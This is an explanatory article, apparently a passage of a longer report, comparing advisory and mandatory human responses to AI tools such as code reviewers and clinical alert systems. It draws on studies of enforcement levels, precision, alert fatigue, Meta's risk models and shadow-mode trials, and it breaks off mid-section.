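# Trial mode and mandatory human action in the rollout of AI tools

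## What do trial mode and mandatory action mean?

Trial mode and mandatory action are two ways to set up an AI tool that checks people's work. In trial mode, also called advisory mode, people see the tool's output but don't have to respond to it. Under mandatory action, work cannot continue until a person acts on the output or explicitly dismisses it. Organisations often use both at once, making a response optional for most work and required where an error would be serious or hard to reverse.

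Suppose a company installs an AI code reviewer. Its developers submit each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared code. A developer reworks the search page, and the AI reviewer comments that one query looks slow. She disagrees or is in a hurry, so she merges anyway, and nobody asks her about the comment. The next day she edits the code that issues refunds, and the AI reviewer comments that a badly timed network failure could make the system pay a customer twice. This time she can't merge the change until she fixes the fault or records that she is dismissing the comment.

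Each of these comments is a finding, a possible problem that the AI tool reports in a piece of work. The refund code is a sensitive path, a category of work where errors can do serious harm or be hard to reverse, such as payment code or drug orders. Commercial products already offer this split. CodeRabbit's *Built-in Pre-Merge Checks*, the manual for part of an AI code-review service, describes three settings for each check, which are off, warning and error. Warning is the default and blocks nothing. Error, together with a companion setting, blocks the merge until someone resolves the problem or overrides the check. Administrators can choose the setting for a single repository, so a company that keeps its payment code in a separate repository can use the error setting there and the warning setting everywhere else.

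### The levels of enforcement

Six levels lie between complete silence and an absolute block.

| Level | What the person sees | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing; the tool runs on real work and logs its output | Nothing |
| Passive display | The finding, alongside the work | Nothing |
| Acknowledgement | The finding, in the way of the work | Confirm having seen it |
| Act or dismiss | The finding, in the way of the work | Change the work or record a refusal |
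| Dismiss with a reason | The finding and a place to explain | Change the work, or refuse and say why |
| Hard stop | The finding and a block | Change the work or, where the system allows it, get a third party's agreement |

In trial mode, the tool displays its output and the person doesn't have to respond. Action becomes mandatory when the person must either act on the output or dismiss it. Acknowledgement is hard to place in either category, because the person has to click but clicking doesn't commit them to anything.

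The People's Hospital of Jianyang City, in Sichuan, first used shadow mode for its software that reviews prescriptions as doctors write them. *Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a period when the system gave no prompts. Pharmacists collected the rules that fired and checked them against drug instructions and guidelines before doctors saw any alerts. The four lowest of the hospital's eight alert levels have stayed in shadow mode, hidden from doctors. Level 6 is close to acknowledgement, since the doctor must confirm before the prescription will save.

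GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, uses passive display by default. According to GitHub, Copilot's comments do not count toward the approvals a change needs. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers to decide whether each Copilot suggestion applies and to update the code if the suggestion adds value.

CodeRabbit's error setting is a clear example of act or dismiss. A developer can tick a box marked "Ignore failed checks", which unblocks that one pull request and tags the failed checks as ignored. The developer doesn't have to give a reason to do this, but GitHub's *Preventing code quality issues from reaching your default branch* describes a merge gate where developers give one when they dismiss a finding.

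How useful a reason is depends on what people enter. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, examined 496 overrides, or dismissed alerts. Clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" from a menu in 218 of them and "other" in 98. Only 18 overrides included a free-text explanation. An auditor reading such a log can see which menu item someone chose, but learns little about whether they considered the alert.

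The hard stop is at the top of the scale. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* (Pan, Lu and Yan, 2026) describes the first kind at a county-level hospital in Zhejiang, where a doctor who gets a level 8 alert cannot appeal and must change the prescription.

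The strength of a check depends on who may dismiss a finding as much as on whether anyone may. CodeRabbit has an option that lets only the requested reviewers, and not the author, ignore a failed check. The author then faces a hard stop by Powers and colleagues' definition, although the setting is still called "error". A check can also be weaker than it sounds. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning level at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital at which a pharmacist, if online, reviews the doctor's reasons. This falls short of third-party consent, because the prescription goes out if the pharmacist does not respond within 30 seconds, and a doctor can overrule a pharmacist's refusal by documenting reasons.

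Medical writers usually sort alerts into three types: hard stops, soft stops and passive alerts. A soft stop interrupts users but lets them continue once they respond, while a passive alert shows information without interrupting and needs no response. But writers use these terms inconsistently. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* reserves "soft stop" for alerts that require a reason, while in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* a soft stop usually needs only an acknowledgement. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard stop" to any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. An alert that requires a reason can therefore be called either a soft stop or a hard stop, so readers comparing results have to check what the clinician had to do.

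The three-way scheme also fails to separate whether an alert interrupts the user from whether the user must act or explain. *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol*, the plan for a primary-care trial, treats these as separate properties. For example, a pop-up that closes with one click interrupts the user but requires no action or explanation, while CodeRabbit's failed check requires the developer to act or explain but shows no pop-up.

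Designers can also separate the enforcement level from the rule that produces the finding. In Sentinel, HashiCorp's software for writing rules that computing systems must satisfy, the person writing a rule describes only the behaviour to control. The operator decides at deployment whether the rule is advisory, "soft mandatory" (someone can override it) or "hard mandatory". According to HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, the only way past a hard mandatory rule is to remove it. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* describes a similar switch between "warn" and "enforce". The same finding can thus change from advice to a barrier without any change to the tool.

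### Accuracy, fatigue and deference

What a duty to respond costs depends on how accurate the tool is, and accuracy has two parts. Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are correct. Recall is the share of all real faults that the tool finds. Writing TP for correct findings, FP for false alarms and FN for faults the tool missed:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose the refund code gains 20 real faults in a year, and the tool reports 50 findings, of which 15 are correct. Precision is 15/50, or 30%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. Under mandatory action, developers must answer all 50 findings to reach 15 faults. Mandatory action doesn't help with the other five faults, because the tool never reported them.

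The 35 false alarms waste time and can also cause alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts when there are many of them or most are unimportant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* cites override rates for medication alerts as high as 96%. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, since a careful doctor facing mostly irrelevant alerts would override most of them. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (about 32%) inappropriate, so about two thirds were defensible.

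Automation bias is the opposite failure, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. A developer might rewrite a correct line because the reviewer flagged it, and perhaps introduce a new fault. A duty to respond could plausibly make this worse where accepting a suggestion takes one click but refusing it requires a written reason.

Either failure can contribute to an error shift, in which errors fall in one place but new errors, delays or work elsewhere offset the gain. For example, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a near "hard stop" that caused clinically important delays to treatment.

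### Checking work and approving actions

In the arrangement described so far, the AI checks work and a person responds to its finding. People often confuse this with a different arrangement, in which an AI agent proposes an action and a person approves it before it runs. The request for that approval is called an approval prompt. Both arrangements are called "human in the loop", and in both the person can respond with a click.

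The finding and the permission prompt differ in what the person already knows. The developer who wrote the refund code already has a view of it, which she can test against the specific finding. Someone approving an agent's action may have no view until the prompt arrives. The prompt appears because the action belongs to a category that requires permission, and it need not point to any fault. If a tired developer dismisses a correct finding, the result is no worse than if the tool had been absent, whereas a tired approver lets through an action that would not have happened without the AI.

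GitHub Copilot can review a developer's change, or it can write the change itself and ask the developer for a review. When Copilot writes the change and the repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked for the work, so someone else must approve the change before it can be merged.

One arrangement can also turn into the other partway through a task. A developer answering findings from GitHub's code-quality scanner may ask Copilot in a comment to fix them, then review and approve the edits it pushes. A newer option removes the person from one of the steps. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's own approval count toward the required number of approvals and can choose which file paths it may approve. The option is off by default.

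### Origins in security software and hospital alerts

Administrators were logging violations before blocking them long before AI reviewers existed. SELinux, a security layer for the Linux operating system, controls what each running program may do. Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* describes a permissive mode, in which SELinux logs operations that its policy forbids but does not block them, and an enforcing mode, in which it blocks them. For machines that had SELinux disabled, Red Hat recommends starting in permissive mode, rebooting, searching the log for denial messages, and switching to enforcing mode if there are none, to avoid failures such as a system that cannot boot.

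A later SELinux feature is closer to the split rollout. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* explains how to make a single process permissive while SELinux keeps enforcing its policy for the rest. Before this, administrators had to make a whole machine permissive to troubleshoot one program, which put everything else on it at risk. The company with the refund code also sets the mode category by category, but it is lenient by default and enforcement is the exception.

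Web browsers have a similar feature. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) specifies how developers can control which resources a page may fetch or execute. A strict policy can break a working site, so its operators can first send the policy in report-only form. According to http.dev's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only*, the browser then reports each violation but still loads the resource, so the operators can measure what enforcement would have broken. In an example from MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, a page triggers a report when it loads something over an insecure connection.

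These security systems do not require anyone to respond. The software either blocks an activity or allows it, and an administrator reads the log afterwards. Hospitals provide a clearer precedent for the duty to respond.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston added drug-interaction alerts to its ordering system in 1996. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) reports that clinicians had to accept or reject the recommendation in every alert, and type a reason if they rejected it. No alert could force a clinician to drop a drug. In 2001 the hospital's parent organisation, Partners, deployed a version with three tiers of alerts. For a very small number of life-threatening pairs, the clinician had to discontinue one drug. For the middle tier, the clinician could keep both drugs but had to give a reason. The lowest tier appeared as on-screen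 information, and the designers insisted that it require no keystrokes.

The tiers reduced the demands on clinicians. Of 16,603 alerts in 31 primary care practices over one year, 73 were in the top tier, 3,770 in the middle and 12,760 (77%) in the lowest, which required no response. Paterno expected the change to reduce alert fatigue and so improve compliance with the serious alerts. AMIA's announcement of a talk by Powers, *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems*, also attributes the three alert types to efforts to reduce alert fatigue.

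*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service, one with tiered alerts and one without. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% and 34%. The 100% is less impressive because those alerts were hard stops, but 34% is worrying for such severe interactions. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests that tiering helps but doesn't prove it.

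### Separating the tool from the duty to respond

When the company guards its refund code, it gets a tool that finds faults and a rule that somebody must respond to what the tool finds. If double refunds become rarer, either the tool or the rule could be the cause. The evidence needs to show whether requiring a response adds safety beyond the tool itself.

Compliance figures cannot show whether firmer enforcement brings more benefit. At the Shanghai hospital in 2024, the share of flagged prescriptions that never went out was 0.99% at the reminder level, 54.2% at the warning level and 96.91% at the mandatory level. The three groups are not alike, because the hospital puts different problems at different levels, and a mandatory level stops prescriptions by design. The percentages also don't show how many of the stopped prescriptions would have hurt anyone.

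Another weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that staff tend to change the tool while measuring it. In Jianyang, the share of prescriptions that passed review rose from 92.20% in October 2022 to 95.98% in August 2023. A prescription failed if it triggered an alert at level 5 or above, and pharmacists were revising the rules and their levels throughout. Alerts about the route of administration fell from 1,745 a month to 20, and Yue and colleagues think an initial mismatch between the software and the hospital's own records may explain the drop. Pan and colleagues report that irrational antibiotic prescriptions fell from 20.46% to 7.80% after their hospital introduced 63 better-targeted rules. This is evidence that good rules help, but it doesn't show what a duty to respond adds to them.

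A clean test would give everyone the same findings, require a randomly chosen half to respond to them, and count the errors that reached patients or customers, along with any delay and extra work. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010) comes fairly close. It assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts against ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with anti-inflammatory painkillers. The alert that required a response was custom-made and the passive one was a commercial product, so they may have differed in other ways too. The trial also compared adherence to the alerts rather than harm to patients.

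## How is it decided which outputs need a human response?

An organisation that requires responses only on sensitive work has to define that work in terms a computer can check. Five criteria are common: where the work is located, what severity the tool assigns to the finding, whether anyone can undo the action, how many people it affects, and who is doing the work. All five are used to estimate the harm an error would do, which nobody knows in advance, so each misclassifies some work.

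### Criteria for sensitive work

A finding's location in the code is the easiest criterion to automate. The company with the refund code could list the folders that hold it and require a response to any finding there. Meta, the owner of Facebook, used such lists during code freezes, when it restricts changes to its live software for periods such as Black Friday. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how managers picked an expert for each area to list the paths that seemed most important. Meta then either blocked changes to those paths or held the changes until the developer gave a reason and, in some cases, got the expert's approval.

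The lists of paths were not very good. When Mockus and colleagues applied them to past changes, the lists covered 27.3% of all changes but only 38% of severe incidents. Holding the same share of changes at random would have caught about 27.3% of incidents. A path rule also holds changes that only edit comments, which can't cause an outage.

Organisations can also decide by the type of code or data. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes skip human review. It excludes code covered by SOX, a US law on financial reporting, and human-written changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain kinds of file. Phrase lists match text rather than meaning, so they can flag a harmless mention of a dangerous function and miss the same function under a new name.

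The second criterion is the severity that the tool assigns. Jianyang's prescription software works this way, and clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, have to acknowledge only the AI's red alerts. But a severity rating depends on context the tool may not have. A missing check that is trivial in a prototype might be serious in refund code. The rating also comes from the same model as the finding, so one error can affect both. A model that misinterprets what a function does may miss the fault and rate the change as safe. RADAR's AI reviewer has to give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 before it approves a change, but the score can be high even when the model is wrong.

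Reversibility matters most for AI agents because they take actions as well as comment on work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

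Dayos, a company in one of the framework's case studies, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent resolves 60% of requests with no engineer involved, needs an engineer's approval to act on 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. But the lowest tier, which Dayos calls fully reversible, includes access requests. If the agent grants access by mistake, an engineer can revoke it, but the person may already have read or copied data.

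Sorting by type of action is simpler. By default, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit files, run commands or make network requests. But actions of the same type can be harmless or dangerous. IMDA gives the example of a developer who has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation. A later command might start the same way and then write an unexpected file, so CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a command looks suspicious.

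The number of people affected is harder to judge from the work itself, so organisations use proxies. Meta holds back more changes when more people are using its products, and its risk models account for whether the code supports critical services that much of the company depends on. Timing is a crude proxy. When Meta froze all changes during busy periods, engineers objected that changes to internal tools couldn't cause an outage for users. Counting the people affected also gives little weight to severe harm to only a few people.

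Canada's federal government uses a broader measure of impact, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which is a mandatory questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions. Its 65 risk questions cover matters such as effects on rights and health, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. The score puts the system in one of four levels, and higher levels require more human involvement. Two features of the scoring can make the level too low. Departments that don't know the answer to a risk question must choose the option with the fewest risk points. The section on impacts also contributes at most 52 of the 169 risk points, or 31%. A system with the worst possible impacts and no other risk points would therefore be placed in the second-lowest level, "moderate impact".

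The last criterion is who is doing the work. RADAR accepts changes from software engineers and data scientists, among others, and from anyone who has made more than 10 changes in the past year, but engineering interns need at least 60 days at the company. For AI agents, the criterion is the record of each "runbook", a preset prompt for one kind of change, which needs 60 days with no production incidents and few reversals. A clean record on easy changes may be weak evidence of how a runbook will perform on a hard one.

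The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that after a series of outages, Amazon had started requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements, and said in a blog post that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

Seniority may be a weaker guide to risk than it seems. In Mockus and colleagues' model of which changes cause incidents, the engineer's experience with the files made no statistically significant difference after controlling for the other factors. The strongest predictor was whether a file in the change had been part of an earlier incident. Experienced engineers may take on riskier changes, which would hide some of the benefit of their experience.

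### When a finding is worth showing

After sorting the work, the organisation still has to decide which findings deserve someone's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula from their work on OpenAI's AI code reviewer. They want findings that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

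P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, which for a large batch of findings is the tool's precision. The cost saved is what the fault would have cost if it had stayed in the code. The cost of checking is the time someone spends assessing the finding, whether or not it turns out to be right. P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct), and the cost of a false alarm is the further damage from a wrong finding, such as a needless edit or less trust in the next finding. Even a correct finding can have negative value. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

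Here is an illustrative case. A finding has a 30% chance of being correct, the fault would cost two hours, checking takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does 20 minutes' worth of further damage. The value in minutes is:

0.3 × 120 − 10 − 0.7 × 20 = 12

In trial mode, the developer could glance at the finding and move on. If she must respond, she has to investigate until she is ready to either change the code or defend leaving it alone. She may also have to write a reason or wait for a colleague's permission. If checking then takes 30 minutes, the value falls to −8 minutes and the finding is no longer worth showing. If the fault would instead take up 20 hours, as a double refund might, the value is 316 minutes even with the longer check.

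Rearranging the formula gives the lowest precision at which a finding is worth showing:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

For the two-hour fault, the minimum is 21% with the short check and 36% with the long one. For the 20-hour fault, it is only 4%, even with the long check. If action is mandatory, the tool therefore needs to be more precise on ordinary work, but an organisation can tolerate many false alarms where each fault takes up many hours.

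The formula leaves out one benefit of mandatory action. It counts the full saving whenever a finding is correct, but people in trial mode ignore some correct findings and save nothing. Requiring a response may increase the share they act on, but this gain has to outweigh the extra checking.

Trębacz and colleagues chose precision over recall for OpenAI's reviewer, accepting that it would miss somewhat more faults. They reasoned that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, however good it is technically. They also think teams should be able to use instructions to adjust the balance for each repository or package, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. The company could then ask for more findings in its refund code than in its search page.

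### Why the same tool is more precise on sensitive work

Precision depends on both the tool and how common faults are. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty. It finds 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs. That gives 90 correct findings and 495 false alarms, so precision is only about 15%. Now suppose 1,000 of the outputs are sensitive and contain half of the faults.

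| | Sensitive work | Other work | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty outputs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Correct findings | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| False alarms | 47.5 | 447.5 | 495 |
| Precision | 49% | 9% | 15% |

The tool distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones equally well in both columns. About half of its findings are right on sensitive work and one in eleven elsewhere, only because faults are more common in sensitive work.

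Suppose the company requires a response only on the sensitive work, and people act on 90% of correct mandatory findings and 30% of correct advisory ones. They would fix 40.5 faults on the sensitive work and 13.5 elsewhere, or 54 in total. If every finding were advisory, they would fix 27.

If the company required a response to every finding and people still acted on 90% of the 90 correct ones, they would fix 81 faults. But they would have to answer 585 findings instead of about 93, and they might answer them less carefully. The split fixes 54 faults, so making everything mandatory would fix more only if people acted on more than 60% of the correct findings.

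Requiring a response is also more efficient on the sensitive work, where it fixes 27 more faults than advice would and takes about 93 responses, or 3.4 per extra fault. Extending the requirement to all other work fixes at most another 27 faults and takes about 493 more responses, or 18 per extra fault. People may also make needless changes after false alarms. If they did so after 10% of mandatory false alarms, requiring a response on all work would cause about 50 needless changes, compared with 5 on the sensitive work alone.

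This depends on choosing the sensitive category well. If the 1,000 sensitive outputs contained only 10 faults, the same rate as in the other outputs, precision would be 15% there too. People would then fix about 32 faults, hardly more than with advice alone.

### How false alarms change people's responses

False alarms partly determine whether people stay above 60%. Researchers who study alarms call the resulting decline in response the "cry wolf" effect. They distinguish compliance, which is how people respond when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how far people trust that no alarm means no problem. A developer complies when she investigates a finding, and relies on the AI reviewer when she skips her own check because it found nothing.

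*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) proposes that more false alarms reduce compliance and more misses reduce reliance, and reports that the data tend to support this. But *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that the precision of a system's alerts affected both compliance and reliance, while the reliability of its silence did not affect compliance. False alarms can thus make people trust silence less even when it is as reliable as before.

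Frequent false alarms from a code review tool could therefore lead developers to dismiss correct findings and to recheck code that the tool had correctly passed. Some rechecking is useful, because the tool misses faults. In the illustrative example, 0.55% of unflagged sensitive outputs are faulty, about nine times the 0.06% rate among other unflagged outputs. Trębacz and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

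False alarms can also make people worse at their other work. In experiments for a dissertation by Colcombe, people used an automated aid to detect conflicts while doing another task. When the aid gave more false alarms, they made more tracking errors and their working memory was less accurate. Alerts that indicated how likely a conflict was did not remove this effect. The hospital with tiered drug alerts got better compliance than the one without, but that is consistent with Colcombe's results because compliance is a different outcome from performance on other work.

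These experiments used monitoring tasks that are simpler than reviewing code or prescriptions, so the size of the effects may not carry over. When action is mandatory, people can't leave a finding unanswered, so weaker compliance from the cry-wolf effect would show up as quick, careless dismissals, which could go unnoticed in a log with a 100% response rate.

### Holding back the riskiest code changes at Meta

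Meta has tested choosing sensitive work by predicting the risk of each change. Mockus and colleagues built two statistical models to replace the experts' lists. The first scores each file on factors such as its size and whether an earlier change to it caused an incident, and holds a change if any file in it is too risky. The second scores the change as a whole, adding factors such as how many files it touches.

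With the same share of changes held (27.3%), the file model would have caught 56% of severe incidents and the change model 60.8%, compared with 38% for the experts' lists. When Meta held less than about 20% of changes, the file model did at least as well as the change model, because a small fraction of files is involved in most incidents. Location is therefore a good criterion if the organisation chooses the locations from its record of incidents. In the illustrative example, with the other assumptions unchanged, a sensitive category as good as the experts' lists would lead to about 48 fixed faults, and one as good as the change model would lead to about 60.

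A risk score can also mislead its users. Changes with more reviewers and better-tested code had a higher predicted risk, probably because engineers were already scrutinising the changes they thought dangerous. Meta could not deploy a model that seemed to encourage less testing, so it chose factors that predicted risk about as well and suggested sensible action.

The file model had its first major test over three days in July 2023. It held 26% of changes, but developers released a third of those by choosing a pre-approved reason. Meta had no major incidents during the test. During the following winter's freeze, the change model held 16% of changes, and developers merged 5.7% after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, developers merged 42% more changes and severe incidents fell by 52%. These results are encouraging, but other things may have changed between the two winters, and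 there was no comparison group.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do better. They trained the models on past changes, then scored 181,052 later ones for risk, of which 305 had caused severe incidents. Meta holds the riskiest 5% of changes on weekends, when fewer engineers are available, and up to 50% when a failure would affect the most users. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

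| Share of changes held | Incidents caught by the existing regression model | Incidents caught by the best language model | Held changes that would have caused an incident (best model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 0.3% |

When the riskiest 5% of changes were held, the best model caught about five times as many incidents as random selection, and it did almost as well in another part of Meta. But more than 99% of the changes it held were harmless, because severe incidents are rare. If each hold takes up an hour on average, holding the riskiest 5% is worthwhile only if catching an incident saves more than about 113 hours. Raising the share of changes held from 10% to 50% requires about 514 extra holds for each additional incident caught. Such low precision would be unreasonable for comments on a search page, but it may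 be reasonable for an outage that affects millions of people.

"Caught" here means only that the model would have held the change. A developer can merge the same code after the freeze ends. Mockus and colleagues say that weekend freezes are mainly meant to delay incidents until weekdays, which makes an incident easier to handle but doesn't prevent it. Longer freezes are meant to get developers to make the change safer.

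Risk scores also let Meta relax its rules. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with "minimal production impact". RADAR uses the same score to decide which changes need no human review. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%, while an AI runbook with a good record can use a 50% threshold. Adams and colleagues report that production incidents were one fiftieth as common among the more than 535,000 changes RADAR reviewed as among other changes. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so a large gap would be expected whether or not a human reviewed them.

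Amazon's Prime Video has a similar plan. Its freezes during live events block every change, though only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). On past data, its model had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. The precision is far higher than Meta's, which may be partly due to Prime Video's higher incident rate. The model would still clear about a fifth of the risky changes, and Prime Video had not yet tested it in shadow mode during live events.

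The best evidence on what a required response adds at Meta comes from a randomised trial reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues. The trial assigned about half of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% to the usual review. The other half got an extra reviewer, and an author who tried to merge without resolving the warning had to give a brief reason. In that group, 9.56% more changes ended up below the risk threshold, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and processing time rose by only 0.45%.

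The trial introduced the required reason and the extra reviewer together, so it can't separate their effects. Paraspatki and colleagues measured risk scores, not incidents. Code authors could clear the warning by reworking a change until its score fell, so some of the improvement may come from edits that lowered the score without making the code safer.

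## How does a tool move from silent running to enforcement?

A cautious organisation can introduce an AI tool in five stages. It runs the tool in shadow mode, shows the findings to a few users in trial mode, shows them to everyone, makes action mandatory on one sensitive path, and then either extends the requirement or withdraws it.

There is no agreed test for moving from one stage to the next. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found little direct evidence from live use. It also cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on how to run silent trials, the medical name for studies in shadow mode. The criteria in this table are therefore reasonable but have no official status.

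| Stage | What to measure | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Number of findings, precision, missed faults | Enough findings are correct to repay the time spent checking them |
| Trial mode, a few users | Share of correct findings acted on, time per finding, timing | Findings arrive while people can still use them, and wrong ones cause no serious harm |
| Trial mode, everyone | The same, for each team and over time | Precision holds up on the sensitive path, but people ignore many correct findings there |
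| Mandatory action on one path | Faults that get through, delays, careless dismissals, needless changes | Fewer faults get through than in a comparison group, at an acceptable cost |
| Extension or rollback | The same, for each new path and each new version of the tool | The requirement stays only where the benefit lasts |

### What shadow mode can show

The log from shadow mode shows how many findings people would have to answer. To estimate precision, people who know the work label a sample of the findings as correct or wrong.

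A small sample can be enough if each fault takes up many hours. Suppose that after about five months the company has labelled 20 findings in its refund code and judged 6 correct. Measured precision is 30%, but with so few findings the true figure could be from about 15% to 52%. Even 15% is well above the 4% minimum for mandatory action on a 20-hour fault, so the sample is large enough to justify mandatory action on faults of that size. But it is too small to establish whether precision exceeds the 36% minimum for a two-hour fault.

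Recall takes more work to measure, because someone has to look for faults in work the tool passed. In the earlier illustrative example, 0.55% of unflagged sensitive outputs were faulty, so a reviewer would read about 180 of them to find one missed fault. It takes less work to wait for faults to surface and check whether the tool had flagged them, but this misses faults that nobody notices.

Developers can also test a tool on old data, which is quicker, but the results may not hold for new patients. *The silent trial*, from 2022, describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. On the original data, its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random patient with an obstruction above a random patient without one) was 0.90. In a silent trial on new patients, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. Doctors would have received those predictions if the hospital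 had skipped the trial. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

El Arab and colleagues report that strong results on past data often failed to hold up in new settings, although one model for blood-culture testing stayed stable. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap. Neither a vendor's figures from other hospitals nor a code-review tool's score on a public benchmark can fill that gap.

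Hospitals also use shadow mode to choose settings. In the NHS evaluation reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team first hid the AI's output from radiologists and clinicians, then used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires researchers to assess bias across patient groups and document how the system handles difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before the system leaves the silent stage.

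Shadow mode remains useful after some people start seeing the findings, because those who don't can serve as a comparison group, as they did at Penda Health. Findings that nobody sees also avoid a measurement problem. If a doctor treats a patient because of a warning and the patient stays well, the warning can look like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which this effect could make a successful model appear to get worse. But in shadow mode the organisation withholds warnings it has reason to think are correct, which becomes harder to defend as the evidence for the tool improves.

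### What shadow mode cannot show

Nobody responds to a hidden finding, so shadow mode can't show whether people would read it, understand it or follow it when it is wrong. The NHS team counted the absence of automation bias as a safety advantage of its design, but hiding the findings also meant the evaluation couldn't measure that bias.

Some technical faults also appear only when people respond. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Penda's team caught while testing its tool, AI Consult. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the click counted as leaving the current field and made the AI review an unfinished note. That could produce another red alert and repeat the cycle. In shadow mode there is no alert to acknowledge, so the loop could not have started.

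The log can record that a finding took 10 seconds, but not that the clinician had already told the patient what would happen next. Penda first considered running its checks when a patient was sent to the pharmacy or laboratory. Testing showed this was too late, because clinicians were uncomfortable taking back advice they had just given, so Penda moved the checks to the moment a clinician finishes a field in the record.

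Shadow mode also can't show whether outcomes improve, because the tool hasn't changed anything. According to *AI as an intervention*, a silent trial can measure something that is close to the model's task and correlates with the outcome of interest, but an ideal evaluation measures safety and the outcome itself. This usually requires a prospective trial, which is expensive. The live studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed include a probable case of automation bias and extra work caused by technical failures, neither of which a silent trial would have revealed.

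### How little a small audit proves

Before moving a tool to the next stage, organisations often have experts check a sample of its outputs for dangerous advice. Penda did this with the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, which gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. The quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases, using a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to rate. Of the other 99 cases, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. The team found no unsafe responses.

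This is encouraging, but it leaves room for a fairly high rate of unsafe responses. If a share p of all responses is unsafe, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n is:

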